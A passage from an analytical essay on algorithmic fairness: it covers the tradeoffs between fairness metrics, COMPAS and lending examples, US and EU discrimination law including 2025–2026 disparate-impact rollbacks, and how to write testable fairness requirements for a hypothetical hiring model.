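This approach needs a reliable record of the outcome and a correct causal model. The employer still can't satisfy both criteria, so the impossibility theorem stands. But the approach gives the employer a better way to choose between them, because lawyers and managers can discuss "may we count the course?" without knowing any statistics. People who disagree about the employer's responsibility for the college's decisions will probably also disagree about the path. The method reconciles only these two criteria, so it does not settle ProPublica's complaint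 about error rates.

### Error rates under a single threshold

The coin program uses one threshold for everyone, yet its error rates differ between the rooms because room B's coins are closer to 50%. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues described the same problem with COMPAS in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017). A larger share of Black defendants had high risk scores, partly because they were more likely to have prior arrests. When more of a group lies above the threshold, its false positive rate tends to be higher, even if the score is accurate and the court treats people with the same risk alike. To equalize the rates, a court would generally need a different threshold for each group, and would then detain some people and release others with the same estimated risk.

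Error rates can also improve without anyone being treated better. Suppose the police arrested about 1,640 more Black residents of Broward County who posed little risk, COMPAS rated them all low risk, and none were arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 23%, the same as for white defendants. Every original defendant would keep the same rating, and about 1,640 people would have been arrested unnecessarily.

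This is a strong objection to using error rates as a target, but it depends on accurate risk estimates. If past policing inflated Black defendants' arrest records, their risk is overestimated, and a single threshold does not treat equal risks equally.

### When ignoring sex hurts women

A measure against statistical discrimination can widen a systemic gap. Hinsch notes that Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, leaves gender out of its scores. Some evidence, though not conclusive, suggests that women are better credit risks than men on average. If so, including gender could raise women's ratings.

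In an invented example, a lender approves applicants who have at least an 88% chance of repaying. All high-income applicants meet that standard, and no low-income applicants do. Among middle-income applicants, 90% of women and 80% of men repay.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 40% | 70% |
| Middle income | 30% | 10% |
| Low income | 30% | 20% |
| Approved if the lender considers sex | 70% | 70% |
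| Approved if the lender ignores sex | 40% | 70% |

A lender that ignores sex rejects all middle-income applicants because 87.5% of them repay, just below its standard. This removes statistical discrimination against middle-income men but creates a 30-point gap in approval rates between men and women. Ignoring sex is meant to prevent discrimination, but if women have lower incomes because employers discriminated against them, the gap is systemic discrimination.

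COMPAS had a similar problem. According to ProPublica, 61.2% of the men it rated high risk in Broward County reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did. A judge who read the score the same way for men and women would overestimate the women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper that argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness, adds that base rates differ far more between men and women than between races. Conflicts between the criteria should therefore be greater for sex than for race.

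### Equality by leveling down

An employer can close a gap by making one group's results worse, as when the trainee employer rejected another 120 capable people from group A. Leveling down can also involve discarding information. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes an algorithm that keeps scores calibrated while equalizing one type of error cost. In the group with the better predictions, it replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate.

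For the calibrated trainee scores, this would mean lowering the average score of qualified applicants in group A from 68% to group B's 52%. The employer would have to ignore what it knows about 86% of group A's applicants and give each of them a score of 50%. No score in group B would rise. The gap between the two groups' unqualified applicants would widen from 12 points to 27, because the average score of those in group A would go up.

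The paper acknowledges that people may find it hard to accept consequential decisions based on randomly withheld information. It also shows that no method can achieve lower error while keeping the scores calibrated and the error costs equal. The remaining options are to level down, drop one of the conditions, or collect data that improve the predictions for the other group. Collecting better data is the most attractive option because it can reduce the gap without harming anyone, but it costs money.

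The leveling-down objection is strongest where nothing is scarce, as with a diagnosis or a risk score, because making one person's result less accurate doesn't help anyone else. It may not be sufficient when the number of jobs is fixed, because a job that one group loses can go to someone in the other.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A model that selects equal shares of two groups with different base rates has to make mistakes. Bargh and colleagues cite a lower bound on these errors by Zhao and Gordon. If the base rates are 51% and 39%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 12%, however good the data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that in Broward County, requiring equal false positive rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by about 7%, and requiring equal detention rates by about 9%, compared with a rule that considered only public safety.

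In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that such calculations measure accuracy against the wrong outcome. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, especially a violent one, but COMPAS predicts whether the defendant will be arrested again for any misdemeanor or felony. Arrests are a biased record of crime. They note, for example, that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. A fairness constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests might therefore make it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime.

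In the article's own experiment, adjusting a model to rate similar shares of each group as low risk substantially reduced its accuracy as usually measured, by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. The experiment also compared the predictions with follow-up data on who reoffended. The article is inconsistent about whether "positive" means high risk or low risk, but its explanation of the results implies the following counts.

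| Mistakes | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly rated high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Other defendants wrongly rated high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black defendants wrongly rated low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Other defendants wrongly rated low risk | 124 | 171 |

The adjustment almost eliminated one kind of mistake, but the total number of mistakes rose from 321 to 424. Whether this leaves society worse off depends on how many of the additional people wrongly rated low risk had really committed another crime, and how many the police had arrested for something they would have overlooked in a white person.

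Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's second case supports their argument better. An earlier study, co-written by Khern-am-nuai, adjusted a mortgage model so that approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. But the model had learned from lenders' past approvals and rejections, not from repayments. The lower accuracy therefore means that the adjusted model disagreed more often with lenders whose decisions the study found to be racially biased, and it is weak evidence of how many of the new borrowers would default.

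In criminal justice, a fairness constraint can reduce the accuracy of a biased model's predictions about crime, because the constraint can overcorrect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai therefore go too far when they suggest that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased should expect no such loss. Suppose the true reoffending rates are 48% and 39%, rather than the recorded 51% and 39%. A model that followed the arrest records would overstate the difference between the groups by 3 points, while one that treated the groups as equal would understate it by 9. The estimates by Corbett-Davies and colleagues also depend on police records, but they are harder to dismiss than most because they concern violent crime rather than arrests of every kind. Finding out which model is closer to the truth would require reliable data on who commits crimes, and as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, only data on who gets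 arrested exist.

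## What discrimination law asks a specification to contain

Discrimination law settles some of these choices by forbidding certain uses of group membership and requiring organizations to justify certain gaps between groups. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an organization treats someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. The European Union counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination. Under the EU directives, a neutral rule discriminates indirectly if it would put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

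These categories do not line up neatly with statistical and systemic discrimination.

| What the model does | Kind of discrimination | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex as an input because group averages differ | Statistical | Disparate treatment | Direct |
| Uses proxies that matter only because they reveal sex | Statistical | Usually disparate impact | Usually indirect |
| Uses a qualification that colleges unfairly refused to one group | Systemic | Disparate impact | Indirect |

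Accurate averages are generally no defense in the first row. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court accepted the average but ruled against the employer, because the statute protects individuals and many women die young. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice similarly stopped insurers from setting prices by sex.

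Proxies are harder to classify. If an employer picks a proxy in order to exclude women, US courts treat the choice as disparate treatment. If a learning algorithm finds the proxy without anyone intending to exclude women, a rejected applicant would usually have to argue disparate impact. EU law differs slightly. In the *CHEZ* case (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters out of reach, at least six meters up, in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the residents' ethnicity was the reason for the policy, even though the policy mentioned only the district.

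### The three-step test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment. Since Congress amended it in 1991, a disparate-impact case has had three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less disparity.

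The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. They may also act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger one if it is based on small numbers.

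The trainee model's ratio of 0.76 falls just short of 0.8. The employer could reach that threshold by selecting 20 more people from group B or 25 fewer from group A. Better predictions would lower the ratio, to 0.6 for a perfect model. Balancing the numbers at a later stage might not excuse the shortfall. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written test at 68% of the white rate, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final result did not excuse the test.

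A ratio of 0.76 moves the case to the second step, where the guidelines call for a validation study, but it doesn't by itself make the model unlawful. The study can show that the procedure predicts job performance, that it samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, or that it measures a trait important for the job. The employer hiring trainees has a model that is much more likely to select qualified applicants than unqualified ones, so it would probably win this step even though the college's discrimination caused the disparity.

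The test therefore tends to allow systemic discrimination that works through lost skill, but it is stricter where the problem is lost evidence. An employer that required a certificate from people who had learned the work elsewhere would have trouble showing that it needed one, and a skills test would be an obvious alternative.

For a machine-learning system, the alternative in the third step may be another model. The developers might find, for example, a second model that selects as many people, and as many qualified people, as the first.

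| | Present model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 500 | 480 |
| Selected from group B | 380 | 400 |
| Qualified people selected | 640 | 640 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| True positive rates (A, B) | 80%, 80% | 77%, 85% |

The second model serves the employer equally well and passes the four-fifths rule, so an applicant could point to it as a less discriminatory alternative. But unlike the first model, it doesn't satisfy equal opportunity. A specification that included both criteria with a narrow tolerance would reject both models.

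Choosing the second model because of its ratio also carries a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case. The Court did allow employers designing a test to consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity. Developers therefore seem to be allowed to compare models before using one, but switching models after applicants have received their results seems risky.

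The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race or sex. The separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues calculated for lenders would therefore be unlawful in a US hiring test, whichever fairness criterion they met.

### The federal government turns against disparate impact

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, signed on April 23, 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It required all agencies to give enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases.

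The fullest legal argument came on June 9, 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, part of the Justice Department, advises the executive branch. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers toward decisions based on race. It interpreted disparate impact as only a tool for detecting probable intentional discrimination, and concluded that each of the three steps must be easier for employers.

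| Step | Under the guidelines or the statute | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | A particular practice causes it | The practice itself, not external factors, causes it |
| Business necessity | A validation study is the main way to show it | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful |
| Alternative | It meets the employer's needs with less disparity | It must work equally well, including on cost, with no reasonable doubt |

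The trainee employer would win easily on this reading. If an applicant proposed that the employer run the preparatory course itself, the cost alone would be enough to defeat the claim. The emphasis on external factors could matter even more, because systemic discrimination by definition begins with someone else's decision. A court that took the phrase strictly might therefore dismiss many such cases at the first step.

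The reading is hard to reconcile with Griggs. The Office of Legal Counsel says courts should presume that some practices are job-related, including high school graduation requirements and aptitude tests, both of which Duke Power used. It replies that Duke Power's conduct carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is true, but the Supreme Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent did not make the requirements lawful. *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) gives the office better support. In that case, the Supreme Court limited a voting rights provision about discriminatory results to circumstances that strongly suggest intent. The Court could limit Title VII in the same way, but has not.

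Other parts of the government have acted on credit and on federally funded programs:

- **Credit.** A second opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), three days after the first, concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. Amendments by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, to the disparate-impact provisions of its credit regulation took effect on July 21. In August, the Federal Trade Commission announced in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context.
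- **Federally funded programs.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers schools, hospitals and others that receive federal money. The Justice Department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed disparate impact from that department's rules in December 2025. The Education Department followed on July 23, 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and so did the Department of Health and Human Services. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

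The EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in July 2026. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the guidelines had encouraged employers to analyze their own workforces and allowed reasonable voluntary action where they found adverse impact or the lingering effects of earlier discrimination. The guidelines also called for employers to consider discrimination "by other persons or institutions", which is close to the definition of systemic discrimination used by Bohren and colleagues. In October the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

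The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and it was there in October 2026. A proposal does not repeal a regulation, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses that the EEOC's agenda states its intentions without changing existing law. The federal Office of Personnel Management has already dropped the guidelines from its own hiring rules, but it still requires selection methods to be job-related and based on sound analysis of the job.

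### What still binds an employer or lender

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and neither an agency nor the president can repeal a statute (American Banker, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The June opinion doesn't bind the courts. Rejected applicants can still bring their own suits against employers, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

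Protection against disparate impact is weaker elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so when an agency withdraws its disparate-impact rule, there may be nobody left to enforce that protection. A patient passed over by a tool like the cost-predicting health algorithm would have to show intentional discrimination to sue under Title VI. In credit, the Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. It recognized such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but warned against basing liability on a statistical disparity alone.

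States can go further than federal law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, even unintentionally, and from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. The executive order directs the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state disparate-impact laws, but this review does not suspend them.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differential treatment and impact. The state has replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Anyone writing a specification for Colorado should work from the new text, because the old duty of care may not carry over. The state's ordinary law against employment discrimination applies under both.

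New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, specifies a metric for auditing automated hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects applicants, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

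The trainee employer would have to publish its score of 0.76, but the law sets no minimum, so the employer could keep using the model. The audit also ignores qualifications, so choosing applicants by lottery would score better than using a perfect model. The law gives applicants and regulators a reason to ask questions, but the audit does not prove that an employer complies with discrimination law.

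### The dispute over disparate impact

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue mainly that it gives employers an incentive to choose people by race. An employer worried about its ratio can protect itself by doing so until the ratio is acceptable, and the FTC considers such balancing the only reliable protection. The FTC adds that nearly every practice affects some groups more than others, so officials can pick almost any target. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who has promised $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification from a real case with no disparate impact on any group, and has not had to pay. Disparities can also come from innocent choices or from outside the organization. Opponents say that judges have long experience of detecting discriminatory motives hidden behind neutral rules.

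Defenders reply that intent is hard to prove and that a needless barrier does the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told ABC News that an unjustified barrier has "essentially the same impact as if you were doing it explicitly". Sixty organizations wrote in a letter about the Education Department's change that discrimination is not always explicit.

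Machine learning strengthens the defenders' case. In Patty and Penn's hiring example, the model with a hundred proxies rejected most of the women who passed the test, although nobody had decided to exclude them. A judge would find no hidden motive unless somebody had noticed the effect and kept the model because of it. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would therefore miss the statistical discrimination that remains after the protected attribute is deleted.

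The objection about incentives still has force, because moving a threshold is quicker and cheaper than validating a model. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for one type of validation study. But it overstates its case in saying the guidelines impose liability for effects alone, since they let an employer keep any procedure it has properly validated. Making it simpler to prove that a model predicts performance would reduce the pressure to balance numbers. Accepting any plausible reason for a procedure would reduce that pressure further, but would also allow rules like Duke Power's.

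### Why European courts avoid a fixed threshold

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed the case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) and found that judges decide case by case whom to compare, how large a gap must be, and what evidence to accept. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court doubted that this gap was large enough to suggest sex discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could do so if it persisted over a long period.

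There are good reasons for this flexibility. The directives cover rules that *would* disadvantage a group, so a claimant may be able to win before any statistics exist. A single threshold would also work badly in some cases, such as a tiny minority in a small firm or a slight disadvantage that affects millions of people for decades. But developers cannot know in advance what gap a court will accept.

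Wachter and colleagues would leave that judgement to courts rather than software. They propose that developers report a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, for courts to interpret. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, among applicants who match on some legitimate condition, and so reports departures from conditional parity. For the trainee model, the result depends on which condition is used.

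| Applicants compared | Group B's share of those rejected | Group B's share of those selected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 55% | 43% | 12 points |
| Those who completed the preparatory course | 37.5% | 37.5% | None |
| Those who had the aptitude at the end of school | 69% | 41% | 28 points |

The employer would want the judge to look at the second row, and a rejected applicant would prefer the third. The statistic doesn't resolve their disagreement, but both sides can use the same figures and see which condition the other has chosen. For this to work, developers have to report more than one condition, because an employer that reported only the second row would appear to have no disparity.

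### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) calls a fairness metric bias-preserving if a model that reproduced its data perfectly would always pass it, and bias-transforming otherwise. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are bias-preserving, while demographic parity and conditional demographic parity are bias-transforming. A perfect model fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups.

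They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means both treating people alike and removing the obstacles that hold groups back. On this view, an organization that uses a bias-preserving metric in an area with a history of discrimination takes the existing inequality as its starting point, and should have to justify doing so. The employer hiring trainees would have to explain why it compares people by their current qualifications when the college decided who could get them.

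That is a useful default for finding systemic discrimination, but the metrics' names can mislead. A bias-preserving metric preserves bias only if the data contain some, and differences in base rates can have other causes. Careless selection can satisfy a bias-transforming metric without repairing anything. EU law also limits how an employer may pursue equal results. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically favored women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. It later accepted a similar rule that allowed employers to consider each candidate individually.

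The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for the providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring and credit. Article 10 requires them to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It sets no metric or threshold, so a provider must choose both. For hiring and credit systems, these duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a specification should cite the amended text and the date that applies to its system.

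### Tests need data that the law restricts

All of these tests require knowing who belongs to which group, and the law often discourages organizations from finding out. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Article 10(5) of the AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Commission's 2025 proposal would extend the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

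US rules vary by sector. Lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, except for certain purposes such as monitoring mortgages. Analysts have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The FTC calls this method "dodgy" and cites criticism of its high error rates for minorities. The criticism is fair, but lenders that cannot ask for the real data have few other ways to check for discrimination.

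The Uniform Guidelines have required employers to keep records by race and sex. DirectEmployers (2026) puts the number of employers covered at 887,869 and the applications they receive at about 1.85 billion a year. Large companies have also had to send the EEOC an annual count of their workers by race, ethnicity, sex and job category. On December 8, 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to end those reports, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

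EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argues that companies had used the figures to set diversity targets and then made hiring decisions by race or sex. She says investigators can still subpoena data when they need them. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Both could be right, since the figures can reveal a disparity that a manager then tries to fix unlawfully. The annual reports were of limited use for testing a hiring model because they counted employees rather than applicants, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them. Losing applicant records would hinder that testing more.

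The law also limits how an employer can correct a gap. In the earlier promotion example, the employer had to add ten points to group B's ratings to undo its supervisors' bias. If those ratings count as an employment test, US law forbids that adjustment, even if the employer can prove the bias. The employer would have to replace the ratings with a better measure. An employer that collects no group data can still be liable, and it won't know that its ratio is 0.76 until a rejected applicant's lawyer calculates it.

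## Writing a fairness requirement that can be checked

If a fairness requirement specifies a quantity, a limit and a population, two testers can reach the same result. These don't ensure that they test for the right kind of discrimination, or that anyone has to act on the results. A complete fairness requirement has twelve parts.

| Part | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Decision | An employer may screen applicants fairly and then hire unfairly |
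| People covered* | People who gave up on applying do not appear among the applicants |
| Protected attributes* | A model may treat the sexes alike but not the races |
| Attributes whose use is justified* | A gap that comes from a relevant skill may be acceptable |
| Kind of discrimination | A test for one kind can miss another completely |
| Reference qualification | It determines whose outcomes the tester compares |
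| Metric* | The same model can pass on one rate and fail on another |
| Threshold | Two groups almost never have exactly equal rates |
| Certainty | A small sample can show or hide a gap by chance |
| Data | Records may be missing or biased |
| Time of measurement | Models, applicants and laws change |
| Who answers for a failure | Otherwise nobody has to fix it |

Ramadan and colleagues list the four parts marked with an asterisk, but call the metric a "notion of fairness". Their example of a justified attribute is eyesight, since a licensing office may refuse to let blind people take a driving test. They do not claim their list is complete. The other eight parts cover problems a writer could leave unresolved after filling in those four.

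A requirement that names "age" as a protected attribute also has to specify the age bands. Regoli and colleagues point out that a system might treat people under 30 and people over 60 equally on average, while people aged 20 to 25 still do much worse than people aged 60 to 65. The writer also has to choose which combinations of attributes to test. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so the trainee employer's 2,000 applicants would average 50 per combination. Leaving an attribute out is risky too. Brun and Meliou (2018) mention in *Software Fairness* a learning algorithm that discriminated significantly more by race after its developers had constrained it not to discriminate by gender.

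A fairness requirement that treats too many attributes as justified can leave nothing to test. Regoli and colleagues describe surveys by Albach and Wright, who asked 2,157 online workers which inputs a model could fairly use. The workers mostly approved of inputs they considered relevant, and they mostly considered an input relevant if it made predictions more accurate. A requirement that adopts this standard permits every useful input, so hardly anything could count as indirect discrimination.

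Threshold and certainty are separate parts of the requirement because a gap can be large but poorly supported by the data. A rule named after the US case *Castaneda v. Partida* flags a group's share of the people selected if it is more than two or three standard deviations from the share expected by chance. Group B has 380 of the 880 selected trainees, about four standard deviations below the expected 440. With a tenth of the applicants and the same selection rates, group B would have 38 of 88, only 1.3 standard deviations below the expected number, and the rule would not flag it. The requirement should also specify which side to favor when data are scarce. "Fail only if the gap is clearly above five points" favors the employer, while "pass only if the gap is clearly below five points" favors the applicants.

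When to measure depends partly on the metric. A lender may wait years to learn who repaid, so it can't check a metric based on repayment when it launches a new model. *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (2021) says that people often understand fairness requirements better once a system is in use, and proposes modeling the requirements so that the system can adapt. A written specification can allow for this simply by setting a date to review the requirement.

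### Two requirements for the trainee jobs

Suppose the trainee employer's first draft is as vague as the loan sentence: "The screening system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their background." One reader may take this as a ban on using group membership. Another may take it as a promise that earlier disadvantages, such as a refused place on the preparatory course, will not count against anyone. These are different requirements, and the employer needs to write them separately:

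- R1: Changing only the group recorded on an application changes the screening decision in at most 1% of valid applications.
- R2: Among people with equal aptitude at the end of school, the selection rates of groups A and B differ by at most five percentage points.

The full versions specify all twelve parts.

| Part | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model's selection or rejection | The same |
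| People covered | Everyone who submits a valid application | Everyone who applied for the preparatory course or a trainee job |
| Protected attribute | Group (A or B) | Group (A or B) |
| Justified attributes | Every input except group | Aptitude only |
| Kind of discrimination | Direct, including direct statistical discrimination | Systemic |
| Reference qualification | An identical application | Aptitude at the end of school |
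| Metric | Share of decisions that change | Difference in selection rates |
| Threshold | 1% | 5 points |
| Certainty | 95% confidence that the share is within the limit | 95% confidence that the difference is within the limit |
| Data | Last year's applications and edited copies of them | School aptitude results matched to the model's decisions |
| Time | Before release and after each retraining | After each year's hiring |
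| Who answers | The model's developers | The head of recruitment |

The employer's model passes R1 because it does not use group membership, so switching the group never changes a decision. It fails R2 because it selects 80% of group A's apt members and 56% of group B's, a 24-point gap that is nearly five times the limit. R2 measures total discrimination, but none of this gap is direct discrimination, because the model passed R1 with no changed decisions.

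The 1% limit in R1 allows 20 changed decisions among 2,000 applications, so a model could reject 20 people from group B solely because of their group and still pass. This employer is only 20 selections short of meeting the four-fifths rule. A small allowance makes sense if the model reads free text, where changing "he" to "she" may shift scores slightly and change a few borderline decisions. If the model never receives the group, the employer could set the limit at zero.

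R1 also doesn't detect proxies, so Patty and Penn's blind employer would pass it. An employer worried about proxies needs a third requirement, for instance that hiring rates differ by at most five percentage points between groups among people with the same test result.

In R2, the choice of whom to count matters most. In the example, all 200 people whom the college refused applied to the employer, but in reality many would probably not apply. If none of them had, group B's apt applicants would be the 300 with training, and the model would select 80% of them, the same as in group A. A version of R2 that covered only job applicants would then show no gap, while one that covered everyone who applied for the course would show rates of 80% for group A and 48% for group B. The wider version is better, but the employer can use it only if the college shares its records and the school's aptitude test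 is a fair measure.

### Who could fix the failure?

The developers can't fix the failure, because better predictions would widen the gap and a lower cutoff for group B would select people who can't yet do the job. The college could fix it by admitting apt people from both groups. To meet R2 while group A's rate stays at 80%, the model would have to select 375 of group B's 500 apt members, 95 more than now. The course raises a person's chance of selection from 20% to 80%, so each extra place adds 0.6 selections on average, and 159 of the 200 people the college refused would need a place. The employer could pay for those places or run a course itself. It could also hire people for their aptitude and train them afterwards, which might suit a trainee job.

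The employer could also comply by leveling down. If it rejected another 95 apt people from group A, the gap between the groups would be exactly five points. To prevent this, the specification needs another condition, for example that the number of apt people selected from either group must not fall.

INCOSE describes a requirement as an agreed-to obligation, and nobody can sensibly agree to an obligation they have no means of meeting. If R2 appears in the developers' contract, they will fail it every year through no fault of their own, or they will be tempted to level down. R2 belongs in the specification of the whole recruitment program, assigned to someone who has a budget for training and can negotiate with the college. The developers can still have the smaller duty of measuring and reporting the gap.

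Regoli and colleagues are unsure whether correcting for unequal incomes in lending decisions would reduce inequality between men and women in the long run, which is a reason not to expect too much from any single system. They note that, on a broad view of equality of opportunity, the main task is to design institutions that level the playing field, so that individual decision systems need no special adjustment. In this case the institution is the college. But the employer can't wait for the college to change before deciding about this year's applicants, and paying for training would help people in group B now.

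### Methods for choosing and filling in the parts

*Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-based Software* (Baresi, Criscuolo and Ghezzi, 2023) offers a decision tree to help a writer choose the metric. According to *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang), the tree's first question is whether past knowledge is relevant. If it is, the user says whether wrong predictions, correct ones or both matter most, and further questions narrow the choice. If it isn't, the next questions concern the predictions themselves and which attributes are legitimate. The original tree leads to twelve statistical definitions of fairness.

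The answer to the opening question can determine whether the trainee employer's model passes. If the employer trusts its records of who is qualified, it will probably end up comparing error rates, and the model will pass. If it doesn't, it may end up comparing selection rates, and the model will fail by 12 points. This is the old choice between "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal", which the tree doesn't help the employer make.

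Criscuolo and colleagues add seven causal metrics, which users reach by saying they want to modify the predictions. That is an odd way to divide the options, since an analyst can measure a causal effect without modifying anything. One of the new metrics, the total causal effect of group membership, would detect the result of the college's refusals. But the tree has no question about when in people's lives the comparison should begin, so a user would find this metric only by luck. Criscuolo and colleagues acknowledge that the extended tree has not yet been tried in real projects. Regoli and colleagues note that people who create similar diagrams warn users not to treat them as firm prescriptions.

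Other tools help identify the relevant protected attributes. *ReFAIR* (Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues, 2024) presents software that takes a user story, a one-sentence description of a feature from the user's point of view, and predicts the field and the type of machine-learning task. It then looks up the sensitive attributes that a catalog lists for that field and for that task, and recommends those that appear in both lists. For a story about a marketer who wants to find customers with similar preferences, it suggests activity, age, gender, geography, race and sex.

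The team tested the tool on 12,401 user stories that they had generated with ChatGPT, and for 97% of them it returned exactly the expected list. The expected lists came from the same catalog that the tool uses, so the result shows that the tool recognizes fields and tasks well but is little evidence that the catalog names the right attributes. A lender who relied on the marketing list, for example, would overlook religion and marital status, which US lending law covers. The team also collected 119 requirements that 20 machine-learning engineers wrote by hand. They had no correct answers to compare the tool's results with, but noticed that it performed poorly on vaguely written requirements, which is a serious limitation because those are the ones where help is most needed.

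Goal models are better suited to deciding which kind of discrimination to target. A goal model is a diagram that links what people want to the options for achieving it. Sothilingam and Yu, in *Toward a Goal-Oriented Argumentation Approach for Fair ML Measures Using i**, add the beliefs behind each option. In their college admissions example, the choice of a fairness measure depends on the belief that "groups are not at a systemic disadvantage". If someone refutes that belief, the measure based on it is no longer justified.

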